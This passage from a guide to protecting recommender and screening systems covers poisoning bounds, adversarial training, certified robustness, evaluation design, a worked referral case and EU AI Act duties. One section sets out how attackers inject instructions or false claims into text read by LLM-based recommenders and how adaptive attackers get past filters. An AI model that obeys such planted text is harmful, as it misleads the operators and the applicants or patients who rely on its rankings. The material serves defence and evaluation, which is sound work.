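In this formula, n is the number of products the user has already rated (not the number of fakes, as in the influence limiter) and r is the manipulated share of the data. Distortion measures how far the predicted probabilities move, on average over products. For predictions of "like" or "dislike", the loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half the distortion, which gives these limits:

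| Products the user has rated | Greatest average loss if 10% of the data is manipulated | If 50% is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 points | 34 points |
| 21 | 5 points | 13 points |
| 139 | 2 points | 5 points |

If a tenth of the data were false, a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation would still be right about 75% of the time for a user with 21 ratings. This limit on the damage holds even if the manipulators coordinate and have seen all the honest data. The limit is weakest for new users, who would also lose the most if users had to rate 21 products before getting any recommendations.

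Nearest-neighbour methods lack this protection. When a prediction turns out wrong, the fake users who caused it may remain among the neighbours while honest users drop out. In a test on Netflix ratings, a nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound, while a linear method and one that becomes nearly linear with enough data stayed below it.

Yan and Van Roy's bound allows a large error for one product if the errors for other products are small. They state that it doesn't guarantee anything about an individual product, and a seller usually wants to promote just one. A vendor that cites this result should also show that its model belongs to the class of models the result covers.

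### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulation by making its task harder. At each step, the software looks for the small change to the model's own vectors that would do the most damage, then trains the model to perform well despite it. This is called a min-max objective:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · max L(θ + Δ), where the length of Δ is at most ε

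θ stands for the user and item vectors, L for the training loss, Δ for the change, ε for its greatest allowed size and λ for the weight of the second term. In the earlier example, Joe's vector (−0.4, 0.6) and that of *Titanic* (0.5, 1.0) had an inner product of 0.4. Moving Joe's vector by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers it to about 0.29, so the model has to learn to rank the film correctly even at the lower value.

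This training covers both promotion and demotion, as long as the false data moves the vectors by less than ε. But an operator can't translate ε into a number of fake accounts, because ten accounts may hardly move the vector of a popular film yet move that of a rare treatment much further than the training allowed for. The method also can't stop someone from selling places in the ranking after the model has scored the items.

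Zhang and colleagues found that attacks mainly affect users whose past behaviour the model fits best, because a model that learns their habits closely also learns the false patterns aimed at them. Their method, VAT, aims to train with larger changes for these users, while the older method, APR, uses the same ε for everyone. The table shows the average share of Gowalla users who saw a promoted venue in their top fifty with LightGCN:

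| Attack | No defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fillers | 0.23% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Bandwagon | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.26% |
| Optimised for deep-learning models | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Tang and colleagues' attack | 0.72% | 0.66% | 0.46% |

Against the strongest attack, VAT reduced the number of users reached per venue from about 215 to 135, which is useful but far from complete protection. APR sometimes made attacks more successful. On news data with a matrix factorisation model, it raised the success of the random attack from 0.03% to 0.08%.

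Neither method made ordinary recommendations worse in these tests. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the usual accuracy score rose from 11.4% to 13.1% with APR and 13.4% with VAT, probably because the training also kept the model from overfitting. A vendor whose model already avoids overfitting may see no such gain. Zhang and colleagues let one attack adapt to VAT and report that it did no better, but they could not adapt Tang's attack this way.

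Wang and colleagues' survey of poisoning describes strengthening a model in another way, by adding attributes, text or images to sparse records of user behaviour. This gives fake clicks less weight, but if sellers supply the text, it also gives them a new way to manipulate the model.

### Guarantees from many small models

None of these training methods offers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that the output changes by no more than a stated amount as long as the attack stays within a stated size. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee for recommenders. It trains a separate model on each of many random subsets of users, then builds each user's list from the models' votes. A fake account can influence only the models whose subset contains it.

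Suppose a service trains 1,000 models, each on a random subset of 200 users drawn from 943 real users and one fake. Each model votes for one film, and the service recommends the winner. Film A gets 600 votes and film B gets 100. The fake user is in about 21% of the subsets, so it can affect about 212 models. Even if all of them switched from A to B, A would still win by 388 to 312. Two fake users could affect about 379 models, and if all of those switched, B would win by 479 to 221, so the recommendation is guaranteed to withstand only one fake user.

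For a list of N items, PORE guarantees that

number of items in both the original list and the list under attack ≥ r

for any attack with at most e fake accounts, even if the attacker knows all the data and the model. The software works out r separately for each user. The calculation uses bounds estimated from a sample of all possible subsets, and in the main tests the chance of an error in any user's r was at most 0.1%.

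The safeguard barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On MovieLens-1M, the share of the ten recommended films that users had rated in the held-out data fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with one method and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with another. The larger drawback is the amount of computation, because the main tests used 100,000 models. Fewer models recommend about as well but give weaker guarantees.

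The guarantees shrink quickly as fakes are added. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, obtained a stronger one by randomly deleting both users and individual ratings, and by assuming that each fake rates at most ten films. They compared the two methods on MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users. The table gives the average number of relevant films in a list of ten, as measured without fakes and as guaranteed with them:

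| Fake accounts | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Ten fake users make up about 1% of all users, the level at which researchers test many attacks. At that level, either method guarantees less than one relevant film for every five users. If each subset has 200 users, only about 9% of subsets contain none of the ten fakes. Subsets of 50 would raise this to 58%, but each model would have much less data about films to learn from. The limit of ten ratings is also hard to enforce, because the average honest user in this data rated 106 films. An operator could apply it to new accounts only.

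These figures are worst-case minimums, and a real attack may do much less harm. But the guarantee doesn't protect against targeted promotion, the attack that operators in these fields have most reason to fear. If r is 9 in a list of 10, the attacker's item may still take the remaining place on every user's list. Jia and colleagues say they cover only attacks meant to lower overall quality and leave targeted promotion to future work. They also calculate the guarantee from clean data, so it doesn't cover fakes that arrived before the calculation.

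### Protecting a model that reads text

Operators of LLM-based recommenders can use four main kinds of defence against prompt injection:

| Defence | What it stops | What an adaptive attacker does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter text before the model reads it | Undisplayed text and known phrases | Rewords the instruction in visible text | Loses some innocent text |
| Pass on only structured fields, such as licence number and years of experience | Commands that fit no field | Enters a false value, or misleads the software that fills in the fields | Loses evidence that fits no field |
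| Train the model to separate instructions from data | Many commands, including some new ones | Presents the command as a fact | May make the model stricter with honest people |
| Limit what untrusted text can affect | Large effects, whatever the wording | Works within the limit | Gives less weight to useful text |

ResumeShield combines filtering with markers that separate the résumé from the operator's instructions. Yang and colleagues mention another option, paraphrasing the text before the model reads it. They conclude from earlier evaluations that existing defences against prompt injection either have limited robustness or make the system considerably less useful.

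A defence that blocked every injected instruction would still let false data through. A screening model has to use a résumé's claims to score the applicant, and "registered nurse since 2015" looks the same whether or not it is true. Paraphrasing the résumé would still leave the false claim in place. Most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés contained no commands, and false news changed far more of the decisions made by Wang and Saxena's trading agent than injected instructions did.

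To stop false data, someone has to compare the claim with a source that its author doesn't control. For a nurse, that may be the public register. Where no such source exists, the operator can limit how much the claim counts:

score = (1 − w) × score from verified facts + w × score from the applicant's own text

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100 and w is 0.2. An applicant with 60 for verified facts and 50 for her text gets 58. Wording that raised her text score to 100 would bring her to 68. No text could gain her more than ten points, even if it used an attack that nobody has invented yet, so the formula provides a guarantee without thousands of models. The guarantee holds only if her text cannot affect the score for verified facts. In a close field, ten points may also move her past thirty people, so the operator should work out how many places an applicant could gain, as well as how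 many points. The formula also lowers the score of an honest applicant whose best work appears in no register.

Limits on actions work the same way. An assistant that has just read a stranger's web page should not be able to save a note, move money or change a prescription without approval. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce this check, because an attacker can try to override an instruction in the prompt.

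### What a human reviewer can add

A human reviewer can phone a former employer or ask an applicant how hidden text got into her file, which no detector can do. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions because their detector may flag honest sellers.

But reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. If 1% of 100,000 product titles were manipulated, GuardAgent, at its error rates on Amazon data, would flag 880 of them along with 2,970 unmanipulated ones. Checking all the flagged titles would take about 320 hours at five minutes each. GuardAgent would miss the other 120 manipulated titles, so reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged titles.

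Reviewers cannot detect some manipulation by looking at a single case. A fake profile may look like an ordinary person who likes popular films, and a shortlist does not show who is missing from it. Reviewers may also defer to the software, as clinicians who oversee treatment advice may, particularly if it gives fluent reasons. They are more useful if they record their own judgement before seeing the detector's result, and if they have the time and authority to overrule it.

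### Matching safeguards to entry points

An operator should start with the entry points that likely attackers have the resources to use, and choose safeguards that fail in different ways. The last row covers the operator and its vendor, whom the safeguards against outsiders would not stop.

| Entry point | Safeguards to try first | Likely response of an adaptive attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
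| Accounts | Identity checks, low starting influence | Buys verified accounts or opens them early | Honest newcomers leave or have little effect |
| Ratings and reviews | Proof of a transaction, medians, influence limits | Refunds real buyers, or earns influence before lying | Honest minority views count for less |
| Clicks, purchases, applications | Delays, group detection, adversarial training | Uses fewer accounts with more varied behaviour | Slower response to real changes |
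| Item text | Structured fields, checks against outside records | Makes claims that no record covers | Unusual but real advantages get lost |
| Uploaded documents | Separate scoring of each document, a cap on unverified text | States a false qualification openly | Good evidence in free text counts for less |
| Web pages | Approved sources, confirmation from an independent source | Plants the claim on several sites | New and small sources get left out |
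| Assistant memory | User approval of each note, with its source shown | Disguises the note as something the user wants | Interruptions, which users may learn to click through |
| Weights, alerts and ranking rules | A log of changes, named sponsors, outside inspection | Hides the payment or builds the bias into the training target | Slower updates and the inspector's fee |

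## Evaluating the system and deciding whether to adopt it

A safeguard that suits an entry point on paper may still fail in a particular system, so a buyer has to test the whole system on her own data with the safeguards switched on. She should decide what counts as a pass before she sees any results, because someone who already wants to buy can find almost any result acceptable. The work goes in this order:

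1. Write down the decision, the people it affects and the harm that each kind of mistake would do.
2. Set a pass mark for every measure.
3. Measure the current process and the new system on the same clean data.
4. Attack the whole pipeline, with budgets taken from the threat model.
5. Repeat with attackers who know the defences, and with several attackers at once.
6. Repeat after changing the data.
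7. Report the results for each group of people and each level of harm.
8. Run the system alongside the current process without letting it affect anyone.
9. Adopt it, restrict it to certain uses, or reject it.

### Harms and pass marks

Researchers usually judge a recommender by how well it serves the person who receives the list. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes also examining how it affects the people behind the items, those who live with the user's choices, and third parties such as the agencies that enforce discrimination law in hiring. For example, when software suggests children's books to teachers, the children end up with the books. Standard datasets contain little or no information about such people, so the operator has to collect it.

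Each kind of mistake then needs a weight. A hospital might count an unnecessary journey as 1, a month's delay in treatment as 10 and a missed emergency as 100. Clinicians and patients will disagree about these numbers, so it is worth checking whether the decision would change if a missed emergency counted as 50 or 200. Some harms also need their own limit, because otherwise thousands of saved journeys could offset a few missed emergencies in the total.

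"Attack success below 5%" is too vague for a pass mark because it leaves out the attacker's resources and the people at risk. A usable pass mark would be that an applicant who lacks the required licence and spends one evening trying to manipulate the system reaches the shortlist in at most 1% of attempts in every occupation. The operator should also write down what happens if the system fails, such as rejection or a repair followed by a new test.

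### The current process as a baseline

A ranker that puts an unqualified candidate on 3% of shortlists is more reliable in this respect than recruiters who do so on 5%. The tester should also try to manipulate the current process. A recruiter who reads a printed résumé can't see white text, but an invented qualification may work as well on her as on the software. A simple rule, such as sorting eligible candidates by years of experience, is a useful third comparison. If it does nearly as well as the software, the employer may prefer it because there are fewer ways to manipulate it.

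The data used as a clean baseline may already contain manipulation. If sellers have been buying reviews for years, the model has learned from those reviews, and adding more fake ones in a test may change little. The tester should therefore check a sample of the baseline by hand, concentrating on items that rose quickly.

### Attacks with realistic budgets

An attack on a ranker must first get through the system's earlier stages. Suppose hidden text survives file conversion in 50% of cases, the résumé passes retrieval in 40% of those, and the text moves it onto the shortlist in 60% of the cases that remain. The whole attack succeeds in 12% of cases, but a vendor who tests only the ranker would report 60%. That test would also miss attacks that keep a rival's résumé from being retrieved.

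*PACT* (2026), a study of a defence for news recommenders, is a good model for designing such tests. The researchers use an attack that rewrites news items so that the recommender promotes them. They train the attack on 3,000 items and measure it on 300 target items, which stay the same for every attack, defence and recommender so that nobody can improve a result by choosing easier targets. They also test the defence against rewrites by a family of language models excluded from its training, against unfamiliar attack strategies, and against attacks retrained against the recommender under test. An operator can use the same design with vacancies or loans, and should also report results for rewrites that keep the facts separately from results for those that change them.

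Testing one attacker at a time can understate the damage. If five clinics cheat their way onto a list of ten, they displace five honest clinics, but five separate tests would each show only one displaced. One attacker may also combine entry points, for example by adding fake ratings that seem to confirm a false description.

The tester then repeats the clean and attacked runs with later records, records from another site, and records with missing fields. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which may change the format or appearance of the images. Even with the same patients, the model may do worse, and a detector trained on the old images may flag the new ones as tampered with.

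### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the attack achieve its aim? | Attack success rate, compared with how often the same result occurs without an attack |
| How far does the item move? | Rank change |
| Does the movement change a decision? | Share of attempts in which somebody crosses the cut-off |
| How much damage do the changed decisions do? | Harm-weighted loss |
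| What does the defence cost when nobody attacks? | Clean accuracy lost |
| Whom does the defence wrongly accuse? | Share of innocent people flagged |

The fourth measure uses the weights chosen at the start:

harm-weighted loss = Σ (mistakes of each kind × weight) ÷ number of decisions

The average change in rank can be a misleading measure of how much an attack or fault affects who is selected. Suppose 500 people apply for a post and the first ten get interviews. An attack lifts one applicant from 40th place to 5th, and the 35 people she overtakes drop one place each. The average applicant has moved only 0.14 places, but the applicant who was tenth has lost her interview. By contrast, a fault that shuffled everybody from 11th to 500th place would move the average applicant about 160 places without changing who gets an interview. An operator should therefore look closely at the people just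 above and just below the cut-off.

The results of real tests also depend heavily on the cut-off. *Towards Robust Recommendation* reports an experiment on DVD data in which fake profiles with random filler items put the target in the top fifty for 98.9% of a neural model's users, up from 2.2%, but in nobody's top ten. A shop that displays ten items would have seen no effect, but this would be little reassurance, since a slightly stronger attack might put the target in the top ten for almost everyone.

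Average prediction error is even less informative. On one set of film ratings in the same paper, an attack that generates its profiles with a neural network raised the neural model's average error only from 0.754 to 0.762 stars. In a separate experiment with clicks derived from the same set, the target was in no user's top fifty before this kind of attack and in the top fifty of 43% of users afterward. The experiments used different kinds of target, so these results are not two measurements of the same event. But if a vendor reports only average error, its system could have either result.

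A relative gain needs the absolute figures next to it. *Band Together* (2026), a study of attacks on recommenders that use product images and text, measures promotion by the percentage increase in the target's hit ratio. Xie and colleagues reported hit ratios for popular and unpopular films separately, and Tang's attack had these effects on LightGCN:

| Target films | Before | After | Relative gain | Extra users reached |
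|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 8.13% | 10.27% | 26% | About 129 |
| Unpopular | 0.46% | 0.78% | 70% | About 19 |

The unpopular targets look more vulnerable than the popular ones when measured by relative gain, but less vulnerable when measured by the number of people reached. The same was true of the venues in Tang's own test.

For a defence, *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes a measure of how much of the attack's effect it removes:

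share removed = 1 − (hit ratio with defence − clean hit ratio) ÷ (hit ratio under attack − clean hit ratio)

If an attack raises the hit ratio from 1% to 5% and a defence brings it down to 2%, the defence has removed 75% of the effect. This percentage is meaningless when the attack didn't work. In one of the paper's tests, the bandwagon attack lowered the target's hit ratio from 0.76% to 0.20%, so the defence had no promotion to remove.

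### What evaluation libraries leave out

Free software can run many of the standard attacks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* compares three libraries. RecAd mainly covers attacks on ratings, ARLib covers attacks on clicks and other behaviour, and ShillingREC, which the paper introduces, covers both. These libraries save testers weeks of programming and let them run the same attack on several models.

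However, their typical settings don't suit hiring, health or finance. The 16 datasets that the paper lists as common in this research instead cover films, books, shopping, local businesses, music, pictures, check-ins and news. In its experiments, fake users equal 20% of the real ones. On a job board with 2,000 real users, that would be 400 fake accounts, far more than most applicants could manage, so the tester should lower the percentage to fit her threat model.

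According to the paper, researchers also lack data on real fraudulent users, so the fake users are artificial, and the attacks simulate only ratings and interactions. Such a library does not test for a hidden instruction in a referral letter, a planted web page or a vendor who takes money from a drug company. It also doesn't check whether a recommended nurse has a licence, or count a missed emergency as worse than a long journey. The operator has to add those tests herself. If a system fails against a simple attack from the library at a realistic budget, she can stop there and save the cost of the other tests, but if it passes, she still needs to run them.

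### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers try an attack many times and it never works. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
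| 108 | About 2.8% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The true rate may be zero, but 108 attempts without a success can't rule out a rate of 2.8% (2.7% by the exact formula). If a hospital received 12,000 letters a year and 1% of them contained the attack, about three attacks a year would succeed at that rate. The hospital might accept this if each success caused a wasted journey, but it would need the larger test if a success could cause a missed emergency.

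One success in 108 attempts raises the bound to 4.3%, and a tester who wants a bound of 0.1% despite one success needs about 4,750 attempts. She should choose the number of attempts in advance. Anyone who repairs the system after each successful attempt and restarts the count on the same cases will eventually report a perfect run, because the repairs will fit those cases.

Repeating an attack provides less evidence than trying a new one. The 108 attacked conversations in the medical experiment by Lee and colleagues came from only 12 scenarios. If each scenario always produced the same result, 108 conversations without a successful attack would provide only as much evidence as 12 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 22%. The bound is also higher for a small group of patients, because only attempts on that group count towards it. If 100 of a test's 3,000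 attempts are on patients who need an interpreter and no attack succeeds, the bound for those patients is 3%.

Even 3,000 independent attempts cover only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. Suppose every attempt uses one of ten ways of hiding text, and none succeeds. An applicant who openly states a false qualification is using an eleventh method, which could work every time without contradicting the bound. The bound applies only to attempts drawn at random from a fixed collection, whereas an attacker looks for whatever works and then keeps using it.

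An attacker who can retry is also much more likely to succeed. If each variant of a text has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who can submit 1,000 independent variants and see the results has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The test should therefore include limits on repeated submissions, and the results should list the entry points, techniques and levels of attacker knowledge that the testers covered. The operator has to rely on safeguards, such as the cap on unverified text, against anything outside that list.

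### A referral recommender from harms to decision

In this invented case, a regional health service handles 12,000 orthopaedic referrals a year, and nurses choose among 40 clinics for each patient. Some clinics are private and earn about €300 on each patient. A vendor offers software that reads the doctor's letter, the clinics' descriptions of themselves and patients' ratings, then lists three clinics.

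The service gives an unnecessarily long journey a weight of 1, a month's delay a weight of 10, and a clinic that can't treat an urgent patient a weight of 100. It sets four pass marks:

- The harm-weighted loss is no higher than with the nurses' choices.
- A clinic that spends up to €5,000 on manipulation increases its share of lists by at most one percentage point.
- Under attack, an unsuitable clinic appears on at most 0.1% of urgent patients' lists, with 95% confidence, for adults and children separately.
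- The defences discard at most 1% of honest ratings.

Surgeons who don't know whether a nurse or the software made each choice then judge 2,000 past referrals, using the software's first suggestion:

| | Long journeys | Month's delay | Unsuitable for an urgent patient | Loss per 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 16 | 2 | 230 |
| Software | 70 | 10 | 2 | 185 |

The software does better, but one more mistake with an urgent patient would have raised its loss to 235 and reversed the result. The service therefore set a separate pass mark for urgent patients.

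The testers next play the part of a clinic that wants more patients. With the whole €5,000 they add 50 false ratings at €100 each, and they also try a description that claims equipment the clinic lacks, which costs nothing. The table gives the share of all lists on which the clinic appears:

| Attack | Original software | After the vendor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| False ratings | 4.5% | 4.4% |
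| False description | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Both | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The original software fails the evaluation. The combined attack on it puts the clinic on 840 more lists a year. If a third of the patients given those lists went to the clinic, it would earn €84,000 after spending €5,000. In a trial with 500 urgent referrals, the false description also gets the clinic onto six lists where including it could have caused serious harm.

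The vendor changes the system to take equipment and licences from the regulator's register, remove ineligible clinics before ranking, and limit the effect of the descriptions. The testers know about these changes, so they switch to claims that the register doesn't cover, such as unusually fast recovery. The right-hand column shows their best results. When three clinics attack at once, each gains 0.7 points. The loss without an attack rises from 185 to 190 because some clinics' real advantages now count for less. This loss is 205 on the following year's records with some waiting times missing. The ratings filter discards 0.6% of honest ratings. All these results pass.

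For urgent patients, the testers use 3,150 referrals that the vendor has never seen, taken from five earlier years, and try a different attack on each. No unsuitable clinic appears on any list. The 3,000 adult referrals give a bound of 0.1%, and the 150 children's referrals give a bound of 2%. The software passes for adults but fails for children, because the service has too few children's cases to find out whether the software is safe for them.

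The software then makes lists for three months while the nurses work as before, without seeing them. It keeps recommending one clinic for 12 days after the only surgeon there has left, because the register updates monthly. The service asks clinics to report such changes at once, and phones the clinic back to confirm each report so that a rival can't get it removed with a false email. The service learns little about manipulation from this trial, because no clinic gains from a place on an unused list. It also needs a separate test, with deliberately wrong lists, to find out whether the nurses will rely on the lists too much once they see them.

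The service adopts the software only for adults, starting in two districts, with a nurse checking every urgent case. Nurses continue to handle children's referrals. If the vendor had refused to use the register, the service would have rejected the software despite its better average.

### After adoption

The operator must log the inputs to every recommendation, including the exact text, the ratings and the model version. If the operator learns in May that a clinic has been lying since January, it can then rerun the affected referrals without the false claim and contact the patients whose lists would have been different. Medical logs are sensitive, so few people should have access to them, and the operator should set a date for deleting them.

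Alerts on sudden rank changes need a threshold based on normal variation. A clinic that belongs on 4% of 1,000 monthly lists will appear on about 40, with a standard deviation of about six. An alert at 59 appearances would go off by chance roughly once a year across all 40 clinics. An attacker could avoid it by raising a clinic's count by two or three each month, so the software should also compare each clinic with its figures from a year earlier.

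Planted test cases are fictional patients for whom the right answer is known, and some of their letters contain an attack. The operator sends them through the whole pipeline every day, keeps them out of the training data, and replaces them regularly so that the vendor can't tune the software to them. They are the quickest way to notice that the vendor has changed a hosted model without announcing it.

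When something goes wrong, the operator needs to return to an earlier version within minutes. Rollback has to include the data, the search index, stored summaries and any assistant memory as well as the model, because if the false ratings are still in the database, the next retraining will bring the problem back. A fallback process has to be ready in the meantime. In the example, this means nurses who still know the clinics, and they could stay in practice by choosing without the software one day a month.

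People who lose from a recommendation need a way to appeal to someone with the authority to change it. A patient should be able to ask why the system recommended particular clinics to her, and a clinic should be able to ask why it is never recommended. Burke and colleagues say it is an open question how a platform can share its results with providers without helping them manipulate it. One compromise is to show each clinic the facts the software holds about it and the share of recommendation lists that include it, but not the weights used to rank clinics.

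Each change to the model, the prompts or the data sources requires repeating the tests. A short set of tests may be enough for a new waiting-time feed, but a new language model requires the full procedure because the earlier results came from a different system.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these tests a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design such systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and the instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover robustness and cybersecurity, so a buyer can ask for those figures too. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model err.

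Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of hiring software that is biased against a group of applicants and becomes more biased by learning from its own decisions. An operator whose vendor retrains the model every few months from logged decisions should ask for the same protection, because this retraining creates the same loop even if nobody describes the system as one that keeps learning.

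The requirement on attacks covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which includes a stranger who poisons ratings but not a vendor that sells places in its own menu, as Practice Fusion did. The article also sets no maximum attack success rate. Systems that conform to official EU standards are presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still under development, so operators have to set their own thresholds for passing.

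### Which recommenders are high-risk, and from when

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. The table combines examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) with the areas listed in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026):

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking candidates for recruiters | Yes |
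| Matching jobseekers and vacancies for an employment agency | Yes |
| Ranking self-employed people on a platform where consumers hire them | Yes |
| A job finder that only the jobseeker uses and controls | No |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness from business data | No |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes |

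A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a provider can't avoid that class by adding a human reviewer. Splitting a ranker into small modules doesn't avoid it either if the modules together influence the decision. Some narrow tools are exempt, such as software that only confirms an applicant's licence in an official register. The Commission's draft guidance isn't binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

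Film and shopping recommenders are not on the list, and neither is software that suggests investments. A site that ranks loans by price is probably not on it either, unless it also assesses the borrower's creditworthiness. Health software can be high-risk because it is a medical device or because it prioritizes emergency patients. The referral recommender in the example might fall into neither group if it only chooses among clinics, so the service should ask the vendor to state the recommender's classification in writing.

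The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the hiring, credit and insurance uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys a ranker in 2027 may therefore use it for years without the protection of Article 15, unless it writes the same requirements into the contract.

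The buyer of a high-risk system also has duties, including monitoring the system and keeping the logs under the buyer's control for at least six months. That period may be too short for the kind of investigation described above, since a false claim can go unnoticed for longer.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms whether or not they use high-risk AI. Once the Commission has designated a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, the platform must assess the serious risks its service poses to society at least once a year, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. It must consider how its recommender systems affect these risks and how people might manipulate the service through fake accounts or automated activity. It must then reduce the risks, for example by testing and changing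 its recommender, and pay for an independent audit each year.

LinkedIn is among the designated platforms, so this duty reaches part of the job market. A specialist job board with 2,000 users has no such duty, although a few fake accounts could distort its rankings far more easily than LinkedIn's. The health service's referral software isn't an online platform, because it doesn't publish users' content to the public.
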